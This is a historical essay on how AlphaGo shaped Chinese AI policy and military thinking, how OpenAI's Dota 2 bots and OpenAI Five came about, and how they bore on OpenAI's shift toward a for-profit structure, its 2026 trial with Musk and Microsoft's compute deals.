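The match in Wuzhen is an even less likely cause, because it took place only two months before the plan came out. A national strategy that fifteen government offices would later have to carry out must have been well advanced by the time of the match. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* answered "Perhaps" to its own question of whether the timing was a coincidence.

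China's list of megaprojects is the best evidence against an immediate change of strategy. Four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, the government published its research priorities up to 2030, and AI did not have its own megaproject. The list may have been nearly final when AlphaGo won. But the government added AI only in February 2017, which suggests that officials took most of a year to change their priorities, and by then they had a reason to do so besides AlphaGo.

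American reports about AI were one reason for the Chinese plan. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding said that some Chinese policymakers concluded from the reports that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI, and Kania said that the reports got more attention in China than in America. Some analysts have also noticed similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan. It is plausible that the reports influenced the plan, since *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) found that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and analyse American reports about AI.

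Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu rose sharply after both the match and the reports, and the largest rise of 2016 came after AlphaGo's victory. The match therefore attracted more public attention, while the reports gave officials something to copy. Ding warns against assuming that Chinese leaders interpret events as Americans would. He thinks the main motive was economic, because China stood to gain more from AI than any other economy. If so, China would probably have produced a national plan without AlphaGo, and the match probably made the plan earlier and more ambitious.

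Investment figures are a poor guide to the effect of the match or of the Chinese government's AI plan. Chinese companies' share of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But the research firm ABI counted only 19 Chinese deals in 2017, against 155 in the United States, so the jump came from a few very large deals.

### What the Chinese military saw in Go

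There is stronger evidence that AlphaGo influenced the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, officers and researchers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and a Chinese military journal published a summary. Kania writes that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but that its thinking on AI was "influenced not by a war but by a game".

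One PLA commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. PLA writers concluded that AI could help commanders make decisions, or even make some decisions faster than people could follow. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting would move too quickly for human judgement. The PLA calls this future "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would matter as much as information technology does today.

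Go is a poor model of war in one important respect, since both players see every stone but a commander rarely knows where all the enemy's forces are. Kania notes that some PLA writers warned against treating AI as all-powerful. She found no official PLA strategy for AI and expected its officers to disagree about it.

The PLA was interested in AI before the match. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI and robotics to stay ahead of rivals, and the Chinese military responded by investing more in AI. PLA writers had also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s American project that tried to predict the results of a commander's options. The workshop shows that AlphaGo changed what PLA officers discussed and made it easier for them to imagine a machine giving advice on strategy. Kania relied on published Chinese sources, which contain much less about whether the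 match changed what the PLA bought.

### The Sputnik story in America

American journalists quickly presented the Chinese plan as a contest with the United States. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) attributed the plan to the "Go debacle". Elon Musk forwarded news of the plan to his co-founders at OpenAI. In August, a press article that CNAS reposted as *China and the US are battling* (2017) called AlphaGo a second Sputnik and a wake-up call for China.

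Others then argued that the United States should be alarmed in turn. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations explained that Sputnik had frightened the United States by revealing that rocketry was critical and that America was behind in it. The article called for a similar surge of American funding for AI, but accepted that China was still behind overall, which weakens the comparison. The Intercept (2019) objected that nobody had defined what beating China would mean, and that the Cold War's main innovation had been a nuclear arsenal able to destroy the world.

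Companies used the story of an AI race with China to seek government money and argue against strict regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that strict rules on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Eric Schmidt, who had said in Seoul that humanity would win whatever the result of the match, chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 about China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

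Some researchers objected early to talk of an AI race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written four months after the Chinese plan, examined the risks of such talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The Transformer article reaches a similar view, but it is not independent support because its author was writing a paper with him.

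The Chinese documents support part of his case. The 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition, so Americans did not invent the rivalry. But its targets were for industrial output, and the government's later "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American rivals.

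The Sputnik comparison returned in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that surprised American investors and officials. Many of them called it a Sputnik moment, according to American Affairs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. A small precedent occurred in 2016, when Chinese officials took the Obama administration's reports as a sign that the United States was about to launch a major national AI strategy. It had still not done so when Kania discussed the reports in 2019.

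## OpenAI's Dota 2 match of 2017 and the decision to seek a for-profit company

### Musk asks for a result

On 19 February 2016, less than three weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Elon Musk emailed his OpenAI co-founders about DeepMind. In the email, which OpenAI later published, he said he thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He also asked for a result within six to nine months that would make talented people take notice. In another email that month, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

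Ilya Sutskever replied the same morning. He thought OpenAI's existing staff could produce a "conventionally significant result" in the time Musk allowed, but that one that changed the field would take longer. He also argued that large computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind about this, partly because of OpenAI's work on Dota 2.

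If the Dota match was the result Musk had asked for, it was about nine months late. OpenAI did not choose the game until November 2016.

### One hero, one lane

In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, described how the team chose Dota 2. They went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a website where people watch others play. The top game, *League of Legends*, didn't run on the Linux operating system and had no interface through which a program could play it. Dota 2 ran on Linux and had an interface they could adapt. In mid-December its publisher, Valve, happened to release a better one for people writing bots.

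DeepMind also influenced how OpenAI handled the project. Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI kept its technology to itself partly because DeepMind had a comparable project on another game but still "had nothing" to show for it (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

In Dota, each player controls one character, called a hero. Waves of weak soldiers, called creeps, march along three lanes defended by towers. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep earns gold to buy equipment. The full game has five heroes on each side and ends when one team destroys the other's base. OpenAI started with the one-against-one version, in which two players fight over a single lane and the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower wins. Both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose main attacks strike at fixed distances.

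About ten people worked on the project. One of them, Rafal Jozefowicz, spent three months writing a rule-based bot by hand. He had played only three or four games of Dota but had watched more than 1,000 hours of it. His colleague Jakub Pachocki then trained a bot by reinforcement learning, and within a week or two it was beating the handwritten one. The researcher Szymon Sidor was surprised to find it working when he came back from holiday.

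Valve's interface gave the learned bot a list of numbers describing the heroes, the creeps and the nearby ground, and the bot chose its actions from these numbers rather than from the screen. It trained by playing against itself, with smaller rewards for basic measures such as its health and the creeps it killed.

The engineers also coached the bot by choosing the sets of equipment it could buy and training its opening separately. At the start of a game, a good player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down, which is called creep blocking. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation learning. But three months later, Brockman said he had spent about a month training a network to copy human players' moves from recorded games, until it could block creeps reliably, and that a colleague had then improved it with reinforcement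 learning. If that network was part of the bot that played Dendi, as his account implies, the announcement was slightly wrong. Creep blocking ends before the opponent comes into view, so this affects only a small part of the game.

The bot improved quickly in the summer of 2017. On 8 May, a tester who was better than only about 15% of Dota players said he was improving faster than the bot. By 30 June, the bot was winning most games against someone better than 58% of players. On 8 July, it narrowly beat a semi-professional in the top 0.01%.

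### The case for more computers

Brockman testified that Pachocki trained the first of these bots on 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the number every week, and each time the bot became about twice as good. They kept expecting the gains to taper off. Six doublings would bring 16 cores to 1,024, which is consistent with Sutskever telling Musk on 12 June 2017 that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 cores.

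In the same email, Sutskever explained why he now thought machines mattered so much. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or one large experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to running large experiments quickly. Until recently, researchers could not spread a single neural network experiment across many machines. If an experiment took 100 days on one machine, a company with 100 machines could run 100 versions of it but still had to wait 100 days for any answer, so a university with one machine could keep up reasonably well. With the new methods, the company could get an answer in about a day, learn from it and start again. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster able to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

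He used Dota as an example from OpenAI's own work. The 1,000 cores were for the one-against-one version, with extremely small networks, and he expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to ensure computing power was "not a constraint".

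A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever extended the argument to AGI. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from networks that took seven to ten days to train. If training took longer, he argued, researchers lost track of their ideas, and if it took less time, they built a bigger network. The speed of the hardware therefore limited what they could discover. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in all. Researchers would then need two to four more years to find the right algorithm by experimenting in a simulation where programs competed with each other, which was close to what the Dota team was doing.

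He also compared OpenAI's 600 graphics processors with his estimates for its rivals: about 100,000 at Google Brain, 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's laboratory, and 5,000 that DeepMind had rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo. His plan to increase OpenAI's total to 5,000 would cost up to $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

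Donations could have paid for the 5,000 processors but not for $10 billion of hardware. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. At that rate of roughly $2 million a month, the new processors would have cost eight or nine months of his donations. At the same price per chip, Google Brain's 100,000 processors would have cost about $270 million, and $10 billion is 37 times that. In the part of his email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever gave no calculation for the $10 billion, but the founders treated it as their fundraising target for at least the next six months.

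Most of Sutskever's evidence came from outside the Dota project. He cited a Google experiment that had used 100 times more computing power than usual and a Facebook paper on training one network across 256 graphics processors. OpenAI would probably have reached the same conclusion without Dota, though perhaps with less conviction, since Dota let its staff watch their own program improve each time they added machines.

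### A week in Seattle

On 13 July, Musk and Brockman discussed how to present the bot. Brockman described the meeting in a text message to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. The two men had agreed to make their announcement around The International, the annual Dota championship, held in Seattle that August. Before the meeting, the plan had been to announce in advance that the bot had beaten the best one-against-one player, and to let people at the tournament play it at a terminal. Musk suggested a match against the best player on the winning team instead. Brockman preferred this idea, and Musk promised to phone someone whose name OpenAI has redacted.

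The bot had beaten its semi-professional tester for the first time only five days earlier, and people could still defeat it by "playing weirdly", as Sutskever had told Musk the day before. The team thought it had about an even chance going into the tournament.

Valve gave the team a converted locker room under the arena and brought professional players there to try the bot. OpenAI published the results along with each player's rating in the full game.

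| August 2017 | Opponent | Rating | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | Won 3–0 |
| Monday 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | Won 2–1 |
| Monday 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | Won 3–0 |
| Wednesday 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | Won 10–0 |
| Thursday 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | Won 6–0 |
| Friday 11 (on stage) | Dendi | 7,300 | Won 2–0 |

Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges that a player can later use to recover health. The bot was good at calculating who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with a wand so early, so it attacked when it should not have. The engineers added the purchase to the items the bot could buy in training, so that its copies would use it against each other. They made this and other changes overnight to an experiment that was already running. They were so tired that two people read every line.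 The new version started at 11 on Tuesday morning.

On Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, the OpenAI team discovered that the new version of the bot was losing health at the start of each game. They trained it further and wrote software that used Monday's version for the opening and then switched to the new one. They finished the software twenty minutes before he arrived. Sidor stood beside Arteezy during the first game, watching the clock, ready to distract him if the bot did something silly during the switch.

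These private games reduced the risk of a public defeat. The bot was improving so fast that Sumail lost six games to Thursday's version, then won two out of three against Wednesday's. By Friday it had beaten players rated higher than Dendi, a former world champion whom OpenAI called an "old-school crowd favorite". In the public match, Dendi lost the first game badly, gave up the second and refused to play a third, according to GeekWire (2017).

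### How much the win proved

Musk posted that OpenAI was the first to beat the world's best players at competitive esports, and that the game was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. In *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*, Morris (2017) wrote that Dota has far more variables than Go and takes place in real time, but that the one-on-one match left out some of the game's complexity. Musk's comparison was fair for the full game, but the bot had played only a small part of it.

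PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* listed other advantages. The bot could play only Shadow Fiend, a hero who depends on precise timing and placement, which programs are naturally good at. It also received exact distances from Valve's interface, while Dendi had to judge them by eye. Brockman answered that the important thing was how the bot had learned, because it had found strategies good enough to beat top professionals by playing only against itself. DeepMind published much stronger evidence for this two months later with AlphaGo Zero.

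In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, published the day after the match, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) wrote that researchers build game-playing programs either to prove that a computer can beat people or to develop new techniques. He thought the result was awesome but only "maybe" a step forward for machine learning. Sidor's account supports this doubt. He said the team had spent perhaps a few person-weeks on machine-learning science and nearly all the rest of its time on engineering. Still, if a known method improved so much with more machines, OpenAI could conclude that buying machines was a good way to make progress.

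Visitors to the tournament soon found the bot's weaknesses. OpenAI let them play it on about 50 computers, and they played more than 1,000 games. Some attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought items that made them faster than the bot and used the speed to kill it early. Several very strong players landed a series of Shadow Fiend's attacks in the first moments of the game.

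The trick with the creeps exposed a general problem with self-play. A program learns to handle what its copies do, and none of the copies had ever run around the map with a crowd of creeps behind them. The engineers could fix one such gap by adding it to the training, as they had done with the wand, but this would not work for the full game, where surprising the other team is much of the strategy. Beating the bot without tricks remained difficult. By November, the best result Brockman and Sidor knew of came from a professional who had played hundreds of games and won 20% to 30% of them by learning to play almost as well as the bot.

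### Musk's warnings on the night

That evening Musk also posted that people who were not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", whose nuclear missiles were then in the news. He argued that governments should regulate AI as they do cars, planes, food and drugs, which can also endanger the public. Reza Zadeh, a computer scientist, replied that AI would not be a danger by itself for the foreseeable future, and that governments should regulate weapons instead.

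Another user asked how anyone could regulate something that a lone hacker might write at night in a garage. Musk answered that AI was far too complex for that and needed "a team of the world's best AI researchers with massive computing resources". Sutskever had made the same argument to him in private. If dangerous AI takes enormous amounts of compute, governments can find the few organisations able to build it, and a nonprofit that wants to be among them needs a lot of money.

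Nothing in the match justified the comparison with North Korea, because the bot could play only one hero and could do nothing outside the game. Musk had held these views for years, and they were part of his reason for helping to found OpenAI. The match gave him a large audience on a night when people were already talking about AI.

### Six weeks of negotiation

At 9:17 that evening, Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman, calling the win "the triggering event" and asking them to meet or talk the next afternoon. According to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*, Brockman testified that Musk was referring to his earlier statement that a major public achievement would mean it was "time to create a for-profit".

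A for-profit company can sell shares to investors, who will put in far more than donors because they expect to get their money back. The founders considered a public benefit corporation, which they called a B-corp, a company that can make profits but whose charter commits it to a public purpose. According to notes of a call that September, Musk said OpenAI should move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was a B-corp or an ordinary company, and that the nonprofit should continue "in some form".

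They found it much harder to agree on who would own the company. Altman suggested equal shares for the four of them. Musk refused and said he could start another AI company with one tweet, Brockman testified. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

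Musk wrote in an email on 13 September that he would have the right to appoint four board members and the other three founders would hold one seat each, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would reduce his share of the seats to a quarter, the lowest he was comfortable with. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

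On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They feared that Musk would keep absolute control once the company came close to AGI, whatever his intentions were at the time. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the issue of control sooner.

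Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He would not fund OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The negotiations had lasted 40 days.

Over the next five months, the founders argued about where else the money could come from. Musk proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla, his car company, and the others refused. In January 2018, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, then rejected it by the end of the month. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a long defence that named AlphaZero and the Dota bot as the two major demonstrations of working systems in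 the past five years. Musk did not change his mind, and on 20 February he said goodbye to the staff.

That December, Musk emailed the founders, giving OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant without dramatic change and saying that humanity's future was in the hands of one person. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email in 2024, but the version in the trial documents names Hassabis. PC Gamer reports that Musk had linked to a newspaper article about AlphaZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing systems. Three months after the email, OpenAI set up a *capped-profit company*, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control.

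### What the witnesses said in 2026

Musk sued in 2024, and the case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Altman took the stand on 12 May to answer the charge that he "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He said the world had reacted to the Dota win "somewhat less than I thought they should have", but that inside OpenAI it had felt like proof that reinforcement learning could handle an enormously complex task. He testified that Musk was impressed and said immediately afterwards that they needed to get more serious and find far more capital.

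Sutskever told the jury that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, Sutskever saw the Dota victory as the start of the discussion about creating a for-profit company. But the discussion had already begun by 13 July, four weeks before the match, when Brockman reported in a message that Musk thought the nonprofit "may not be the right one now" and that "ilya and I agree". Sutskever may have meant the start of formal negotiations, or he may have confused the events of July and August after nearly nine years.

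Their testimony that Musk called for a new company on the night of the win also helped OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that he had known about the for-profit plans and supported them. But Musk himself testified that he had supported a for-profit entity and objected to his co-founders "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). His testimony is stronger evidence than Altman's or Sutskever's account because it made his own case harder to win.

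On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury therefore did not decide who was right or have to consider whether the Dota match mattered. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

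### Did the match cause the change?

The founders were discussing a new structure well before the match. In November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's public launch, Musk wrote to Altman that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The subject came up again on 13 July 2017, while Musk and Brockman were discussing a possible merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. On 21 July, three weeks before the match, Musk forwarded a newspaper report on China's national AI plan and called it "maybe another reason to change course", which implies that he already had others. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company for research and hardware from the start of 2018.

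The founders' own financial gain was another motive. In August 2017 Brockman asked in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Musk's lawyer read this as greed. Brockman's later entries are mostly about whether OpenAI could raise enough money, but he and Sutskever had already told Musk that the prospect of financial returns affected their judgement.

OpenAI's main technical reason for seeking a for-profit company came from the Dota project, not the match. OpenAI had learned in June that adding machines improved the bot, and it would have known this even if Dendi had won. The team also learned little about the bot's strength from the match, because it had already tested the bot against Sumail the day before.

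The match did affect the timing. Musk asked for a meeting within hours of the win, and the founders made their first detailed proposals that month. The strongest evidence that he had planned this is a 13 July meeting in which he and Brockman discussed both the public event and the company's structure. Brockman's message does not connect the two topics, so the link depends on his testimony that Musk had promised to act after a major public achievement. Without the match, the founders would probably still have started negotiating by the end of 2017, since Brockman's timetable had the new company starting in 2018.

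Musk and OpenAI each chose documents that suited them. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted his wish for OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" but left out the rest of his sentence, about a B-corp or C-corp. OpenAI says it realised in "early 2017" that it needed billions of dollars, but the earliest emails it published on the subject are from June. The match could look less important if unpublished emails from that summer showed that Musk had promised the same next step after some other event.

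Brockman's journal is less open to this objection, because he wrote it for himself and Musk's lawyers obtained it. On 6 November 2017, when the talks were over and Musk doubted that any donor would give them $10 billion, Brockman hypothesized that it would be a "totally diff world" for fundraising after OpenAI had finished its robot hand and won at Dota with full teams of five.

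## OpenAI Five and Microsoft's money, 2017 to 2019

It took OpenAI until April 2019 to win at Dota with full teams of five, which Brockman hoped would change its fundraising. Microsoft had refused to pay for the attempt, but invested $1 billion in OpenAI three months after it succeeded. Microsoft's internal emails, which came out in Musk v. Altman, show a much less direct connection between the win and the investment than the timing suggests.

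### Five copies of one network

OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five on 25 June, soon after the program began beating amateur teams. About seven times a second, each hero's copy of the network received some 20,000 numbers describing what its team could see and chose an action. The networks had a memory, so they could take into account an enemy who had walked out of sight.

The networks had no way of sending each other messages, so OpenAI used the rewards to teach them teamwork. A setting called "team spirit", written *τ* here, ran from 0 to 1 and fixed how much the heroes shared:

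hero's reward = (1 − *τ*) × its own reward + *τ* × the team's average reward

As an invented example, if one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 2. With *τ* at 0, the hero keeps all 10. At 0.5 it gets 6 and each teammate gets 1, and at 1 all five get 2. OpenAI raised *τ* from 0 to 1 during training, so the heroes learned to look after themselves before learning to make sacrifices. It also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, because otherwise two copies of the program could have learned to leave each other alone while both collected rewards.

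A good move in Dota may pay off only minutes later. In reinforcement learning, programmers usually make a distant reward count for less than an immediate one, by multiplying it by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. OpenAI Five took a step every 0.133 seconds, so a reward counted for half its value after a delay of

0.133 × ln(0.5) / ln(γ) seconds

OpenAI gradually raised γ, the factor that sets how much the system values future rewards, from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the half-life of a future reward's value from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the training method was half a second.

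Most researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that planning so far ahead would need fundamentally new methods. OpenAI Five instead used a larger version of the system that had trained the bot that played Dendi. It played about 180 years of Dota against itself every day, running on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. That was roughly a hundred times as many cores as the one-hero experiments had used a year earlier. Sutskever had expected at the time to need at least ten times as many.

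The program played 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had abandoned. OpenAI also varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level at random during training. An early version of the one-hero bot had beaten other programs but played badly against people. It began beating people after the team introduced this variation.

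People still wrote part of the program by hand, including the order in which heroes bought equipment and the control of the courier that delivers it. In June 2018 the version of the game it played also left out wards, which let a team see hidden parts of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. OpenAI admitted that both were central to professional play. By April 2019 it had added them, and the only remaining restrictions were the limit of 17 heroes and a ban on items that let one player control several units at once.

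### Two defeats and a win

OpenAI Five improved quickly in the spring of 2018. The version of 23 April was the first to beat OpenAI's handwritten bot. In mid-May it split two games with the best team of OpenAI employees, who were about average Dota players. By 6 June it was beating them easily. It then won two of its first three games against an amateur team and did the same against a semi-professional team, which surprised its developers.

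On 5 August OpenAI staged a public warm-up in San Francisco against five strong players, including the former professional Blitz. In his speech (*OpenAI Five intro*), Brockman compared the size of the program's networks to that of an ant's brain. The program won the first two games and lost the third, after viewers on Twitch picked a terrible set of heroes for it, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. Later that month it lost both games against professionals.

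Berner and colleagues describe a weakness of the early versions that may have contributed to these defeats. The program preferred big fights between whole teams to gathering resources for later. It could win in 20 minutes if those fights went well, but if it fell behind it had no way to recover, and its losses often took more than 45 minutes.

The version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions came from a single training run that began on 30 June 2018 and lasted ten months. Such a long run was difficult because Dota's publisher changed the game about every two weeks, the team kept adding features, and a network normally has to start from scratch when its inputs change. OpenAI developed a technique it called "surgery", which enlarges a network so that it at first behaves as it did before. For example, a new input can start with no weight, and the network can learn to use it later. The team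 used surgery more than twenty times, and moved the program to a new version of Dota eight days before the final match.

At its peak, training used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network, six times the total used in June 2018. The network had 159 million parameters, about 20 times as many as AlphaGo's.

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would hold a final tournament on an "unrestricted game", for a large cash prize. The match against OG on 13 April 2019 still had the two restrictions. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman told the audience that OG was "simply on another level" compared with the other teams the program had played, and that nobody knew what would happen. OpenAI Five won 2–0.

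Berner and colleagues point out that two games against one team can't show whether a program has weaknesses that other players could exploit. So after the win, from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though OpenAI counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before the first move. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, some more than once. This was an improvement on the one-hero bot, which visitors had found reliable tricks against soon after its win in 2017.

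The program kept some advantages over people. It received the position and health of everything in view at once, while a player has to click around the map to check them. In June 2018 it reacted to events in 80 milliseconds, faster than any person, but by the end OpenAI had slowed its reactions to 217 milliseconds, close to the human average of 250.

### What OpenAI's staff learned about scale

OpenAI's main lesson was that existing methods, given enough compute, worked far better than it had thought. In its 2018 announcement, it attributed this underestimate to researchers not "giving today's algorithms enough credit". Staff had already told Y Combinator in 2017 that a good engineer was more valuable to the team than someone spending months on exotic models.

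The team's experiments support a more qualified version of this lesson. Berner and colleagues increased the amount of game data the program learned from at each update by a factor of eight, which takes about eight times as many machines, but early training went only about two and a half times faster. They also found that data quality mattered more than compute. Training slowed significantly when the program learned from games that were only a few minutes out of date, and when it reused each piece of data eight times, it might never learn to play well.

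After its program beat OG, the team trained a second one from scratch, using the final settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new program beat the first in more than 98% of games. Most of the compute in the original run had therefore gone into ten months of changing the game, the network and the settings. OpenAI learned from Dota that scale works once the engineering is right, and that getting the engineering right also takes a lot of compute.

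Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any two-team contest that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel.

On 23 April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who was still passing news to Musk after he left OpenAI's board, wrote to him about a conversation with Altman. She reported that the "sharp rise in Dota bot performance" was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her note appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the messages released in the lawsuit.

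OpenAI dates the first version that could beat its handwritten bot to the same day. That version was still no better than an average human team, so the staff were probably reacting to how fast the program was improving. The note gives no date for AGI, and people can expect it sooner than before and still think it decades away, so its absence by 2026 doesn't mean the prediction failed, despite PC Gamer's joke. There is more reason for caution because the news reached Musk third-hand, through Altman, who in the same conversation was describing plans to raise money within weeks. The note shows that the worry existed but not how many people shared it, because Zilis gave no names or numbers.

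### Microsoft's first discount

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" Amazon was OpenAI's first supplier of computing. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the trial documents, found that Amazon was supplying $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract that came up for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to move to Azure, its cloud computing service. In an August 2016 presentation, its staff listed the benefits they expected, including a reputation in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors, and contact with developers and start-ups. Games played no part in Microsoft's interest, as OpenAI had not yet chosen Dota.

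The people involved described the price differently. In late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" over three years. Under Microsoft's draft terms, OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million if it promoted Azure. Musk wrote that this made him nauseous, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, then told Musk that Microsoft would do the deal "for a full $50m" with no strings attached.

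The $50 million Teller mentioned was almost certainly the size of OpenAI's discount, although GeekWire took it to be the amount OpenAI would pay Microsoft when this exchange first came out. Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive, wrote a year later that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of services. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, which gives the fullest account of these emails, reports that OpenAI paid $0.24 for an hour on a graphics processor with a list price of $1.15. At those prices $10 million buys about $48 million of computing, so the discount on some other services may have been larger.

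Tanzer wrote that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but that OpenAI would use up all its computing in half that time. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had absorbed a $15 million loss.

### The request for $300 million

In June 2017 Musk phoned Nadella to ask for much more, 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest graphics processors, so that OpenAI could train a program to beat the best Dota players. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that "Nadella agreed", and PC Gamer repeated the claim. But Musk told his colleagues by email only that Nadella would discuss the idea with his cloud team and that there was "a good chance they will do it". The email deserves more weight because Musk wrote it straight after the call, and because Microsoft's executives were still arguing about the request that summer before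 they refused it.

Nadella congratulated OpenAI's founders on 11 August, the day the bot beat Dendi. Musk thanked him and promised to "make sure people know about Microsoft's help". Later that month Altman wrote to Nadella to propose a "big partnership" on the five-player game. He said it would need "probably something like $300M" of computing at Azure's list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only a small part. He thought it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

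Altman's figure is about what Musk's machines would have cost. At $1.15 an hour each, 10,000 graphics processors running day and night for three years come to $302 million. The win over Dendi therefore gave Altman a good moment to ask, but the request had been made two months before the match.

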